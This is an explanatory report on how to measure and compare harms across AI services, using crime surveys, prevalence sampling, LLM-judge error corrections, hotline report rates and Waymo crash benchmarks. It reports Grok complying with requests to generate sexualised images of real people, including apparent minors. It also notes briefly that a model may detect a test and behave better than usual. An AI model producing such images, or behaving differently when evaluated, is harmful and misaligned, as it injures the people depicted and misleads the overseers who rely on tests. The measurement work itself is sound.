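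In 2024, the US survey introduced a new questionnaire to a random half of its sample, while the other half answered the old one. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives the new results.

| 2024 rate | Old questionnaire | New questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Violent victimizations per 1,000 people | 23.3 | 28.7 |
| Sexual assaults per 1,000 people | 2.0 | 3.2 |
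| Robberies per 1,000 people | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Property victimizations per 1,000 households | 97.6 | 138.0 |

People were assigned to the two versions at random, so both halves should have experienced about the same amount of crime. The gap in violence could be partly due to chance, but the gap in property crime is far too large for that. Part of the property gap exists because the new version counts vandalism, but without vandalism the property rate would still be about 128. The higher figures may be more accurate, since better questions help people remember, but they could also include more incidents that shouldn't count.

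An analyst who overlooked the change could even get the direction of the trend wrong. The rate of violence in 2025 was 25.7 per 1,000 with the new questionnaire, which looks like a 10% rise from the 23.3 measured with the old one. With the new questionnaire in both years, the rate fell from 28.7 to 25.7, though the drop was not statistically significant. The same problem would arise if two AI companies each wrote their own survey questions, so a fair comparison has to ask both companies' users the same questions.

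Refusals to take part are a growing concern. In 1993, close to 90% of the people selected for the US survey answered it. Lohr (2025) notes in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* that by 2024 the figure was about 49%, the lowest until then. In 2025 it fell to about 41%, and a lapse in government funding also prevented interviews in October and November. Lohr points out that the published confidence intervals don't include errors from refusals or inaccurate answers.

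In England and Wales, participation fell from 64% before the pandemic to 42% in 2022–23. The statistics regulator suspended the survey's official accreditation, then restored it after a review. The Office for National Statistics says that its sample remains representative, and it gives more weight to the kinds of people who take part less. That corrects for having too few young men, for example, but if young men who have been attacked are less willing to talk to an interviewer than other young men, the estimate will still be too low.

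Some victims take part in a survey but don't say what happened to them. Few people will describe abuse by a partner aloud in the home they share, so respondents in England and Wales answer those questions privately on a tablet. Questions about what someone told a chatbot while suicidal would need similar privacy.

### Surveys of deepfakes and online platforms

Surveys have found far more AI-related harm than official counts suggest. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries this was one child in 25. The figures come from a study with ECPAT, a network of groups against child sexual exploitation, and INTERPOL, the international police organisation. By comparison, the Internet Watch Foundation found about 4,500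 illegal AI-generated images in 2025. The study counted children and the foundation counted images, but the gap suggests that most such images never reach a watchdog.

Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About 6% said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 13% said they knew someone it had happened to. The second figure can't be used to estimate the number of victims, because a whole class may know the same victim.

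These surveys measure how common the harm is, but they can't rank AI providers, since victims seldom know which software made the picture. Social media platforms are easier to compare because people know which one they were using. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California asks a panel of US adults whether they have had a negative experience in the past 28 days on each platform they use. Everyone answers the same question, and the count doesn't depend on the platforms' own moderation. The answers still depend on who uses each platform and what they regard as negative.

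Meta ran a much larger survey of bad experiences in 2021, with about 238,000 Instagram users. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that 13% of those under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. In a lawsuit the same year, US states contrasted the survey with Meta's public reports. About 28% of the users surveyed said they had seen bullying in the past week, whereas Meta had reported that only five or six of every 10,000 views on Instagram were of bullying or harassment.

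The two bullying figures can both be correct. If 5.5 of every 10,000 posts seen are bullying, someone who sees 600 posts a week has about a 28% chance of seeing at least one. Users and Meta may also disagree about what bullying is. But a reader who saw only Meta's published figure would probably not have guessed that more than a quarter of users encountered bullying every week.

### Rare harms and mistaken answers

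An ordinary survey can measure a rate as high as one child in 25, but many AI harms are much rarer. If Providers A and B each have a million users and each harm affects a different user, A's 1,000 harms affect 0.1% of its users and B's 2,000 affect 0.2%.

The number of respondents needed to measure a rate is

respondents = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. To measure A's 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 0.0002², or about 96,000 people. Only about 96 of them would be victims.

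All 96,000 also have to be A's users. If 5% of adults use A, a survey of the general public would have to approach about 1.9 million people to find that many, even if nobody refused. The US crime survey, one of the largest of its kind, interviews about 240,000 people in a typical year. A could survey its own users much more cheaply, as Meta did, but then it would control the questions and decide whether to publish the results.

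Wrong answers are an even bigger problem. Some people misread a question, press the wrong button or answer as a joke. If 1% of A's unharmed users wrongly answered "yes", the survey would record about 960 false reports of harm alongside the 96 real ones. A's harm rate would appear to be 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error without correcting this inflated rate.

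The formula that corrects a detection tool's count works here too, but it is just as sensitive to small errors. An analyst who assumed that 1% of answers were mistaken when the true figure was 1.1% would estimate A's harm rate at double its true value.

The errors also make companies harder to compare. If 1% of unharmed users at both companies mistakenly reported harm, A would score 1.1% and B 1.2%, so B would look only slightly worse. If B's error rate were 0.9% instead, both companies would score 1.1%.

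The detailed questions in crime surveys are important because they help catch mistaken answers. A person who says "yes" by accident will struggle to describe when the robbery happened and what the robber took, so staff can discard the answer. A quick online poll with a single yes-or-no question has no such check. The surveys of deepfakes are still fairly safe from this problem. If 1% of Thorn's respondents had answered "yes" by mistake, that would explain only about a sixth of the 6%.

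### Harms that nobody can describe to an interviewer

Surveys miss people who don't know they were harmed. The Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales* estimates that there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, nearly half of the survey's headline total. But someone who gave money to a fake charity and never found out will answer "no" when asked about fraud. The survey also didn't ask about fraud until October 2015, so for more than 30 years its headline figures left out what is now the largest category.

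Even among victims who know about the fraud, hardly any could name the company whose software the fraudster used, and the victim of a deepfake may never have used an AI product. Surveys can therefore compare AI providers much better on harms to their own users, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, than on harms that users do to other people.

Detection effort can also affect survey answers indirectly. Suppose A warns people when it discovers that one of its users has tried to defraud them, and B never does. More of A's victims will know what happened and which company was involved, and will report this in a survey, while B's will blame nobody. A would look worse because of its openness, as it does in the raw counts.

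Surveys also miss people who died after following a chatbot's advice, just as crime surveys that interview victims miss murders. Someone in the middle of a delusion that a chatbot encouraged can respond, but may describe the conversations as helpful. Conversation logs can still contain evidence of such cases.

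## Random samples checked by one standard

An analyst who reads the conversations doesn't have to rely on what victims remember or understand. The analyst can draw a random sample of everything that happened on a service, label each item by one written standard and calculate the share that is harmful. Social media companies call this share *prevalence*.

If one team labels a million random conversations from each of Providers A and B, it should find about 100 harms at A and 200 at B. With samples that large, chance would almost never reverse the order. The ranking is correct even though A has caught 900 of its harms and B only 150, because a conversation's chance of being sampled doesn't depend on whether the provider noticed the harm in it.

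### How Meta and YouTube measure prevalence

Meta samples views, so a post that a million people see counts for much more than one that nobody sees. Facebook (2019), as Meta was then called, compared the result to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. This method produced the estimate of five or six views of bullying in every 10,000 that US states contrasted with Meta's user survey.

The company used to emphasize a different number, its *proactive rate*, which is the share of the hate speech it acted on that it had found before any user reported it. The rate had passed 97% by the time Facebook (2021) explained that it does not measure what the company missed. If B's staff found all 150 of its known harms without help from users, B's proactive rate would be 100%, even though 1,850 harms remained undetected.

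Meta gives prevalence as a range, for example 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views for adult nudity, to allow for chance. A range that narrow would require a sample of about 730,000 views if every view were equally likely to be chosen. Meta reduces the uncertainty by sampling more heavily where violations are common, but very rare violations still require an enormous sample.

YouTube calculates its *violative view rate* in a similar way. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company samples views, has reviewers check the videos, and works out the share of views that went to videos breaking its guidelines, excluding spam.

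Outsiders have examined both methods at the companies' invitation. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes an advisory group that received confidential details of how the company samples and labels posts. Google hired the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett, who read the company's documents, interviewed its data scientists and analysed summary data. In Analysis Group's *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), Barnett calls the method "thoroughly sensible".

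That is good evidence that the statistics are sound, but it isn't an audit of the labels. The NZ Herald pointed out that YouTube itself decides which videos break its rules, so the rate could fall because YouTube became more lenient.

### Why extra moderators don't raise the rate

A company can use its detection tools to choose the sample without biasing the result. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that does this every day. It picks risky and widely seen content more often than the rest. The usual correction is to weight each sampled item by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

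Suppose a classifier marks 100,000 of A's 10 million conversations as risky, and these contain 900 of its 1,000 harms. The team labels 10,000 of the risky conversations and 90,000 of the others. It should find about 90 harms among the risky ones, each standing for 10, and about 0.9 among the others, each standing for 110. The estimate is then

90 × 10 + 0.9 × 110 ≈ 1,000

with a standard error of about 140. Labelling 100,000 conversations picked with equal chances would also give 1,000 on average, but with a standard error of about 320. A better classifier therefore makes the estimate more precise without making it higher.

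Hiring more moderators doesn't raise prevalence either, and should lower it if the moderators remove harmful content before anyone sees it or ban people who would have produced more.

The figure can still change if a broader definition counts more content as violations, or if new labelling instructions change how reviewers treat doubtful cases. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that AI tools will help measure prevalence from the next reports onwards. If those tools are stricter than the previous labellers, the prevalence Meta reports will rise even if what people see stays the same. Meta could measure the effect by labelling one sample both ways, much as the US crime survey gave its old and new questionnaires to random halves of its sample.

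Definitions are also the reason that Meta's rates and YouTube's can't rank the two companies. Each applies its own rules to its own service.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit any picture on the platform with Grok in one click. Many users asked Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could sample them without xAI's help.

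The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) is the best known of these studies. The group drew 20,000 images at random from the 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool labelled 12,995 of them, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualised images of people. That share implies about 3 million such images among the 4.6 million, or 190 a minute. A manual check found that 101 sexualised images in the sample showed people who were clearly under 18, which scales up to about 23,000 overall.

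With 20,000 images, the main figure has little sampling error. Its 95% interval is about 64.3% to 65.6%, or 2.97 to 3.03 million images. The estimate for children rests on only 101 cases, so its interval is proportionally wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Labelling errors matter more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate gives its tool an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged images that are truly sexualised). The true number of sexualised images in the sample is

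flagged images × precision ÷ sensitivity

If precision and sensitivity were both 95%, the errors would cancel and the estimate of 3 million would be right. But an F1 score of 95% could also come from perfect precision and a sensitivity of about 90%, or the reverse. The total could therefore be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.3 million, a range ten times as wide as the one due to chance. This assumes that the images used to test the tool resembled the sample.

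The definition is more open to criticism than the arithmetic. It includes anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary-looking beach picture counts. The group didn't examine the prompts or the original pictures, so it acknowledged that it couldn't assess consent or tell whether an original was already sexualised. Others dropped that caveat, including an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), which describes all 3 million pictures as non-consensual.

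Other teams used different definitions. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports a study of 20,000 images for AI Forensics, a European non-profit, which repeated the exercise two weeks later in *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026). *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives a separate estimate by New York Times reporters. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) covers a later period, after X had restricted the feature.

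| Study | Dates | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Photorealistic sexualised people, including in swimwear | 65% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised women | At least 41% of images |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | People in minimal attire | Under 10% of images |
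| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | User explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied | 3% of conversations in which Grok made an image |

The three estimates from the height of the episode are compatible. The New York Times figure is the lowest partly because it leaves out men, and the newspaper called it conservative. TechSpot reports a higher estimate of 85% by the researcher Genevieve Oh. According to Indicator, the detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. That is far below 190 a minute, but Copyleaks counted only non-consensual images in the stream it observed.

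The first study would count a bikini picture nobody had explicitly asked Grok to sexualise and the second would not, so the drop from 65% to 3% doesn't mean the problem shrank by 95%. The two AI Forensics figures are a better guide to the trend, since both measure minimal attire. They fell from about half to under 10% within two weeks, during which X limited Grok's image-making to paying users. The number of images also fell sharply, so the number of people in minimal attire must have fallen by even more than the share.

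### What the Grok samples left out

Removing images before an analyst draws the sample can hide harm that has already happened. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that by 15 January only 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on X. If the Center had sampled what remained online that day, with the total number of images unchanged, it would have estimated about 6,700 such images instead of 23,000. X was right to delete the images, but the lower estimate would have left out images that people had already seen.

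Fontana and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. They collected 51,477 conversations containing an image by Grok, but couldn't retrieve the pictures from 1,436 of them. They confirmed 1,526 cases of abuse among the rest. The rate for the full set would be 2.96% if none of the conversations with missing pictures were abusive, and 5.75% if all of them were. The true rate may well be above 2.96%, since abusive pictures are more likely than others to disappear.

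Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. If X had banned those nine beforehand, the rate would have dropped from about 3% to 2.4%, even if every other user had behaved the same.

None of these samples covers private use. Conger and colleagues note that X's restrictions in January didn't extend to Grok's app or website, where people could still make sexual images. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cites a report that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Much of that may harm nobody, but public posts on X are clearly a poor guide to how people use Grok overall.

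xAI's total of more than 127,000 hotline reports by 22 April 2026 can include private use. But if xAI had searched half as hard, it would have filed fewer reports, while the estimate of 3 million images would have stayed the same. The two figures also count different things, since the hotline covers child exploitation and most of the 3 million images show adults.

The estimate of 23,000 images of children uses a definition that includes children in swimwear, so some of the images may be legal. One report can also cover many images, so the estimate doesn't show how many reports xAI should have filed. Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, reports that Musk denied being aware of "any naked underage images" from Grok. The estimate doesn't contradict him, because it isn't limited to naked images.

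Hotline reports are better than random samples for catching offenders. Techdirt notes that police have arrested people for making abuse images with Grok, in some cases because of X's reports. A random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images would leave out more than 99.5% of them, so it would miss most offenders.

### Correcting the labeller's mistakes

AI labelling makes large samples affordable, but its mistakes matter more when harm is rare. Fontana and colleagues used an AI model to flag 2,643 conversations, and a human checker rejected 1,117 of them. The model had wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of the harmless conversations, but without the human check the measured rate of harm would have been 5.3% instead of 3%. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, about a third of the images were harmless, so the same error rate would have added less than one percentage point to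 the 65% counted as harmful.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, used earlier to recover A's true harm rate from its inflated count, also works for a labelled sample. The analyst subtracts the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) from the apparent rate, then divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1.

Suppose an AI labeller flags 0.15% of a provider's conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.999. The true rate is

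(0.0015 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0005 ÷ 0.799 ≈ 0.0006

or about 0.06%, less than half the apparent rate. If the specificity is 0.9985 instead, the result is zero, and false alarms explain every flag. To measure specificity closely enough to separate these two cases, people would have to label about 61,000 harmless conversations.

Researchers have recently applied the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method of choosing human-labelled examples that narrows the interval. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 0.968, so any apparent rate below 3.2% became zero after correction.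 That is tolerable when similar pairs are common, but a judge with the same specificity would be useless for measuring a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

The correction can also fail. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had one dataset with only three examples for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that missed most faults flagged nothing in one batch. That left nothing to correct, so a rate near zero from such a judge is not evidence of safety.

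*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that analysts can use one set of error rates to compare models only if the judge errs at the same rates on each. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.999 on A's conversations but 0.9985 on B's, perhaps because B's chatbot writes more bluntly. If the judge flags 0.15% of B's conversations and the analyst uses A's specificity, B will appear to have a harm rate of 0.06% when the correct estimate is zero. It is safer to have people label a sample from every provider.

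The human labels also have to come from the right mix of cases. Fontana and colleagues tested their AI model on 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it hadn't, and found that it missed very few cases. But the model had left 47,398 conversations unflagged, so a single missed case among the 100 would correspond to about 470 overall, enough to raise the rate from 3% to 4%.

Human labellers make mistakes too. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed labellers the AI judge's verdict, which could have nudged them towards agreeing with it. Labellers shouldn't see an AI judge's verdict or the provider's name before they decide.

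### Running the same test on every model

Another way to equalise effort is to send identical requests to every provider's model and grade the answers by one standard. A provider then can't improve its score by searching less for harm, and nobody has to read private conversations.

But a test measures how a model responds to the test's requests, and harm also depends on what people ask for. Suppose A's model fulfils 10% of harmful requests and B's fulfils 5%. If A receives 10,000 harmful requests a year and B receives 40,000, A's model fulfils 1,000 and B's fulfils 2,000. The test correctly shows that B's model refuses more often, but B's service still has twice the harm.

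The choice of requests matters just as much. After X tightened its rules in mid-January, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A test of only bikini requests would have shown the new rules working almost perfectly. In the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed a few weeks later, only about 5% included a request for swimwear. Far more users asked for more revealing clothes in other ways, often through a series of small edits that could each look innocent.

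A tester could draw requests from a random sample of real use and keep them secret so that providers can't train their models to pass. But a model may detect the test and behave better than usual. Tests also tend to miss safeguards outside the model, such as bans on repeat offenders, so a careful provider can look worse than it is.

### Getting access to private conversations

Outsiders could sample Grok's images because they were public, though X resisted. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data under the part of the EU's Digital Services Act that gives researchers access to public posts. X refused, so they collected conversations through ten accounts created for the purpose. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems. Musk sued the Center for Countering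 Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

Most chatbot conversations are private, and users have good reasons to keep them private. Volunteers could donate their chats, but people who use a chatbot for fraud won't, and neither will many people who have discussed suicide with one. So a representative sample has to come from the provider.

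The provider could run an outside team's labelling program on its own computers and release only the totals. That protects privacy better than handing over the conversations, but people still have to read some of them to measure the program's errors. At A's harm rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has only about a one in ten chance of containing any harm, so the readers would need to concentrate on risky conversations, which are often the most personal. The law also limits who may look at child abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate took steps to avoid viewing any that might be illegal.

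A provider that chooses the sample itself could leave out embarrassing conversations. To prevent this, an auditor could require a complete list of conversation identifiers, without the conversations' contents, and draw the sample from it at random. Conversations that users had since deleted would remain on the list, so the auditor could at least count the missing ones and calculate how much they might change the result.

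## Rates and shared denominators

Few outsiders can sample private conversations, so people usually compare companies of different sizes by dividing each one's count of reported harms by how much people use its service. This corrects for size but not for detection effort, and can make the comparison worse. Suppose B grows to 60 million conversations a year, with the same harm rate and sensitivity as before. It now has 12,000 harms and finds 900 of them, as many as A finds among its 10 million conversations. The raw counts make the two companies look equally dangerous. The rates are 0.9 reports per 10,000 conversations for A and 0.15 for B, so B looks six times safer, although its conversations are twice as likely to cause harm. The raw counts were less misleading only because B's size happened to make up for its poor detection.

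### Hotline reports per user

Turning the hotline totals for early 2026 into rates requires user numbers, which companies count differently or don't publish. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* collects the best available figures. The research firm Sensor Tower, which uses one method for every app, put ChatGPT at about 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026 and Claude at about 245 million. The only figure for Grok is the 117 million monthly users that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, gave for March. The xAI total below assumes that xAI kept reporting at the same pace after 22 April, when its published figure ends.

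| | Reports, January–June 2026 | Monthly users | Reports per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126,597 | 1.1 billion | 115 |
| Anthropic | 15,079 | 245 million | 62 |
| xAI | about 205,000 | 117 million | about 1,750 |

OpenAI filed more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic but less than twice as many per user, so most of the gap between their totals came from OpenAI having more users. The number of users doesn't explain xAI's total, since xAI filed about 15 times as many reports per user as OpenAI.

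Whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the higher rate depends on the denominator. OpenAI counts weekly users. The 1.2 billion it announced in late September would give about 105 reports per million users, but the reporting period had ended three months earlier. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) puts the number just under 1 billion in late July, which gives about 127 per million.

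Neither figure can be compared directly with Anthropic's 62, which is based on monthly users. Dividing by weekly users instead of monthly users raises every company's rate, and raises it most for companies whose users return least often. Anthropic doesn't publish a weekly user count for Claude. If fewer than about half of Claude's monthly users open it in a given week, Anthropic has more reports per weekly user than OpenAI.

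Claude's rapid growth could also reverse the order of the rates. Similarweb, another research firm, estimates that Claude's mobile app had 9 million monthly users in August 2025 and 157 million a year later. The hotline reports cover six months, but the figure of 245 million users is for May alone, and the half-year average was probably lower. If Claude's average was below 131 million while ChatGPT's was 1.1 billion, Anthropic's rate was higher.

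A company's own user count can make its rate of harm look lower. Google announced 900 million monthly users for its Gemini app in the same month that Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. Using Google's number instead of Sensor Tower's would lower any rate of harm per user by about a quarter. Pollsters can instead ask the same question about every chatbot. In their latest survey from spring 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found that about 4.3% of US adults had used Claude in the past week, with a 90% interval of 3.4% to 5.4%. But the hotline totals aren't limited to American users, so this figure can't serve as their denominator.

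Users may also be the wrong thing to count, because some use a chatbot far more than others. The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds* points out that Claude has no cheap subscription, so the users it keeps tend to pay and to use it more. If a typical Claude user sends twice as many messages as a typical ChatGPT user, Anthropic's rate per message is about a quarter of OpenAI's.

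Dividing by uploaded images could give the opposite result. Suppose ChatGPT users upload ten images a month each and Claude users upload four. OpenAI would then have 1.9 reports per million images and Anthropic 2.6. Since most of Anthropic's reports come from matching uploads with known abuse images, uploads are the best denominator for those reports. For abusive images that a chatbot makes, the number of images it generates would be a better denominator.

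It is hard to decide who counts as an xAI user. According to Social Media Today, X has about 550 million users, and only about a fifth as many people use Grok. The SpaceX filing doesn't say how it counts use of Grok inside X. Fernández says xAI monitors public interactions with Grok, many of which take place on X. Dividing by X's users instead of Grok's lowers xAI's rate from about 1,750 per million to about 370, still more than three times OpenAI's.

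### Why reports per user are not a harm rate

Reports per user still depend on how sensitive a provider's detection is. Without hash matching, Anthropic's rate would have been about 10 per million instead of 62. The number of reports can also differ from the number of cases. OpenAI reported 126,226 pieces of content in its 126,597 reports, almost exactly one each, whereas xAI may have filed nearly five reports per offending user in 2025. If OpenAI filed one report per offending user, counting those users instead of reports would shrink the 15-fold gap between the companies to threefold.

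Differences in detection probably don't explain all of a 15-fold gap. If both companies' users offended equally often and both companies divided cases into reports the same way, the gap would mean that OpenAI found less than 7% of its cases, even if xAI found every one. That would be surprising for a company that scans uploads with both hash matching and a classifier. xAI's high rate is therefore a good reason to investigate Grok, but it doesn't show how much more abuse Grok's users commit, or whether Grok makes the images.

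### Comparing the same mix of uses

Two companies can have different harm rates because people use them for different things. For example, B may have a higher rate than A if B's users mostly make images and image conversations cause harm more often than text conversations.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Image conversations | 2,000,000 | 7,000,000 |
| Harms in image conversations | 600 | 1,750 |
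| Image harm rate, per 10,000 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Text conversations | 8,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Harms in text conversations | 400 | 250 |
| Text harm rate, per 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

Overall, A has 1 harm per 10,000 conversations and B has 2, as before. But B is safer than A for images and more dangerous for text. Most of B's extra harm comes from its larger share of image conversations.

*Direct standardization* recalculates both rates as if the companies had the same mix:

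standardized rate = share of images × image rate + share of text × text rate

With half images and half text, the results are

A: 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75 per 10,000

B: 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.83 = 1.67 per 10,000

B's twofold excess has disappeared, and B now looks slightly safer than A. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to compare populations of different ages, because a town full of pensioners will have a high death rate even if it is a healthy place to live.

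The result depends on the mix the analyst chooses. With A's own mix, which is 20% images, the rates are 1.0 for A and 1.17 for B. With B's mix, which is 70% images, they are 2.25 and 2.0. The rates are equal at 40% images. When the order changes like this, it is better to publish the image and text rates separately, because a single overall rate leaves out the useful information. For someone who only wants to write text, A is the better choice even when its overall rate is higher.

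Standardization also doesn't reduce B's 2,000 harms. A regulator with one inspector should probably still send them to B's image tool, because it causes more harm than all of A's products together. B may also be responsible for its mix if it advertises image-making heavily or makes it the first thing a new user sees.

The calculation used the true number of harms, which outsiders don't know. If A found 90% of its harms in each use and B found 7.5%, the standardized rates of *reported* harm would be about 1.58 and 0.13. A would look more than 12 times as dangerous as B, even though their true rates are nearly equal.

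### The US crash-reporting order

Automated driving has the most developed comparisons of any AI product, partly because people agree on the denominator. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required certain companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers self-driving cars and *Level 2* driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while a human stays fully engaged. Under the original rules, a company had to report a Level 2 crash if the system had been on in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash was serious enough, such as one where an airbag went off or someone went to hospital.

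NHTSA published the first results in June 2022. According to the National Law Review, 12 companies had reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of them, or about 70%.

The regulator, NHTSA, gave two warnings that count against concluding from this that Tesla's system was the most dangerous. One, in its 2022 summary, was that a manufacturer might not know about a crash unless the owner got in touch. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, but many other cars don't, and NHTSA said that such data links were the most common source of reports. If Tesla had learned of 90% of its reportable crashes and the other companies of 30%, the true totals would have been about 303 and 397, and Tesla's share would have been 43%.

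The other warning was about exposure. NHTSA had no figures for how many cars each company had on the road or how far people drove them, because manufacturers held that information and didn't have to report it. A carmaker whose customers used driver assistance every day would have more crashes than one whose customers rarely switched it on.

Like the law on child-abuse material, the order requires companies to report what they know but doesn't require them to look. A May 2026 notice from NHTSA still describes a duty to report crashes that a company receives "notice of". Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* says that Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another, in Philadelphia, when federal investigators called after a month. Consumer Reports wants companies that are technically able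 to receive crash data to be required to identify crashes. That would help with carmakers that ignore data they could collect, but cars with no data link would still go unmonitored.

The carmakers' trade group, Auto Innovators, told NHTSA that crash data has limited usefulness without the number of vehicles or miles. That is true, but its members have those numbers, and a study by MITRE (2025), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, showed that they can share them. Several manufacturers pooled mileage for individual vehicles, some of it sent automatically and some collected when owners visited a dealer. The manufacturers' methods varied, but the pooled data gave results on driver-assistance features consistent with earlier research.

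### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
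| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

People look much harder for Waymo's crashes than for anyone else's, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. Waymo's cars are covered in sensors, and it must report even contacts that cause trivial damage. In 41% of its reported crashes with other vehicles or fixed objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Human drivers seldom call the police about a bump like that, so dividing all of Waymo's reports by its miles and comparing the result with police statistics would make Waymo look far worse than it is.

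Waymo deals with this partly by leaving minor crashes out of its main comparison. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. The benchmark of 3.77 is the police-reported rate divided by 0.68, which implies a police-reported rate of about 2.56. The correction favours Waymo, which acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. But even if police had recorded every injury crash, Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human one.

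The other two benchmarks have no such correction, because Waymo knows of no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. If police miss some, Waymo's advantage is larger than the table shows.

The benchmark also has to count crashes in the same unit. When two human drivers collide, the denominator includes both cars' miles, so the benchmark counts two crashed vehicles. Counting the collision as only one crash would make human drivers look safer relative to Waymo than they are.

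Waymo then adjusts for location, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where Waymo operates but 1.95 in Phoenix. Within each city, it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The overall benchmark combines the cities in proportion to Waymo's miles. Multiplying each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there gives a total of about 1,024 expected injury crashes, compared with the roughly 183 that Waymo had.

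This is direct standardization with Waymo's own mix as the standard, so it shows how human drivers would do on Waymo's routes, not how Waymo would do on theirs. Waymo had fewer injury crashes in all five cities, from 65% fewer in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco, so the ranking, unlike that of A and B, doesn't depend on how much weight each city gets.

### Criticisms of Waymo's figures

The journalist Andrew Hawkins notes that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo replies that it must report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, that NHTSA can investigate if something looks wrong, and that anyone can download the list of reports it used. This answer is strong for crashes in which a Waymo car hit something, but weaker for those it may have helped cause without touching anything, for example by stopping suddenly in front of two other cars.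 Waymo excludes these because police data don't count vehicles that made no contact. The exclusion is fair only if Waymo's cars cause such crashes no more often than human drivers do.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also object that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmark leaves out motorways, so the comparison is still fair for the roads it covers, but the 82% can't be assumed to hold on very different roads, such as a snowy mountain pass.

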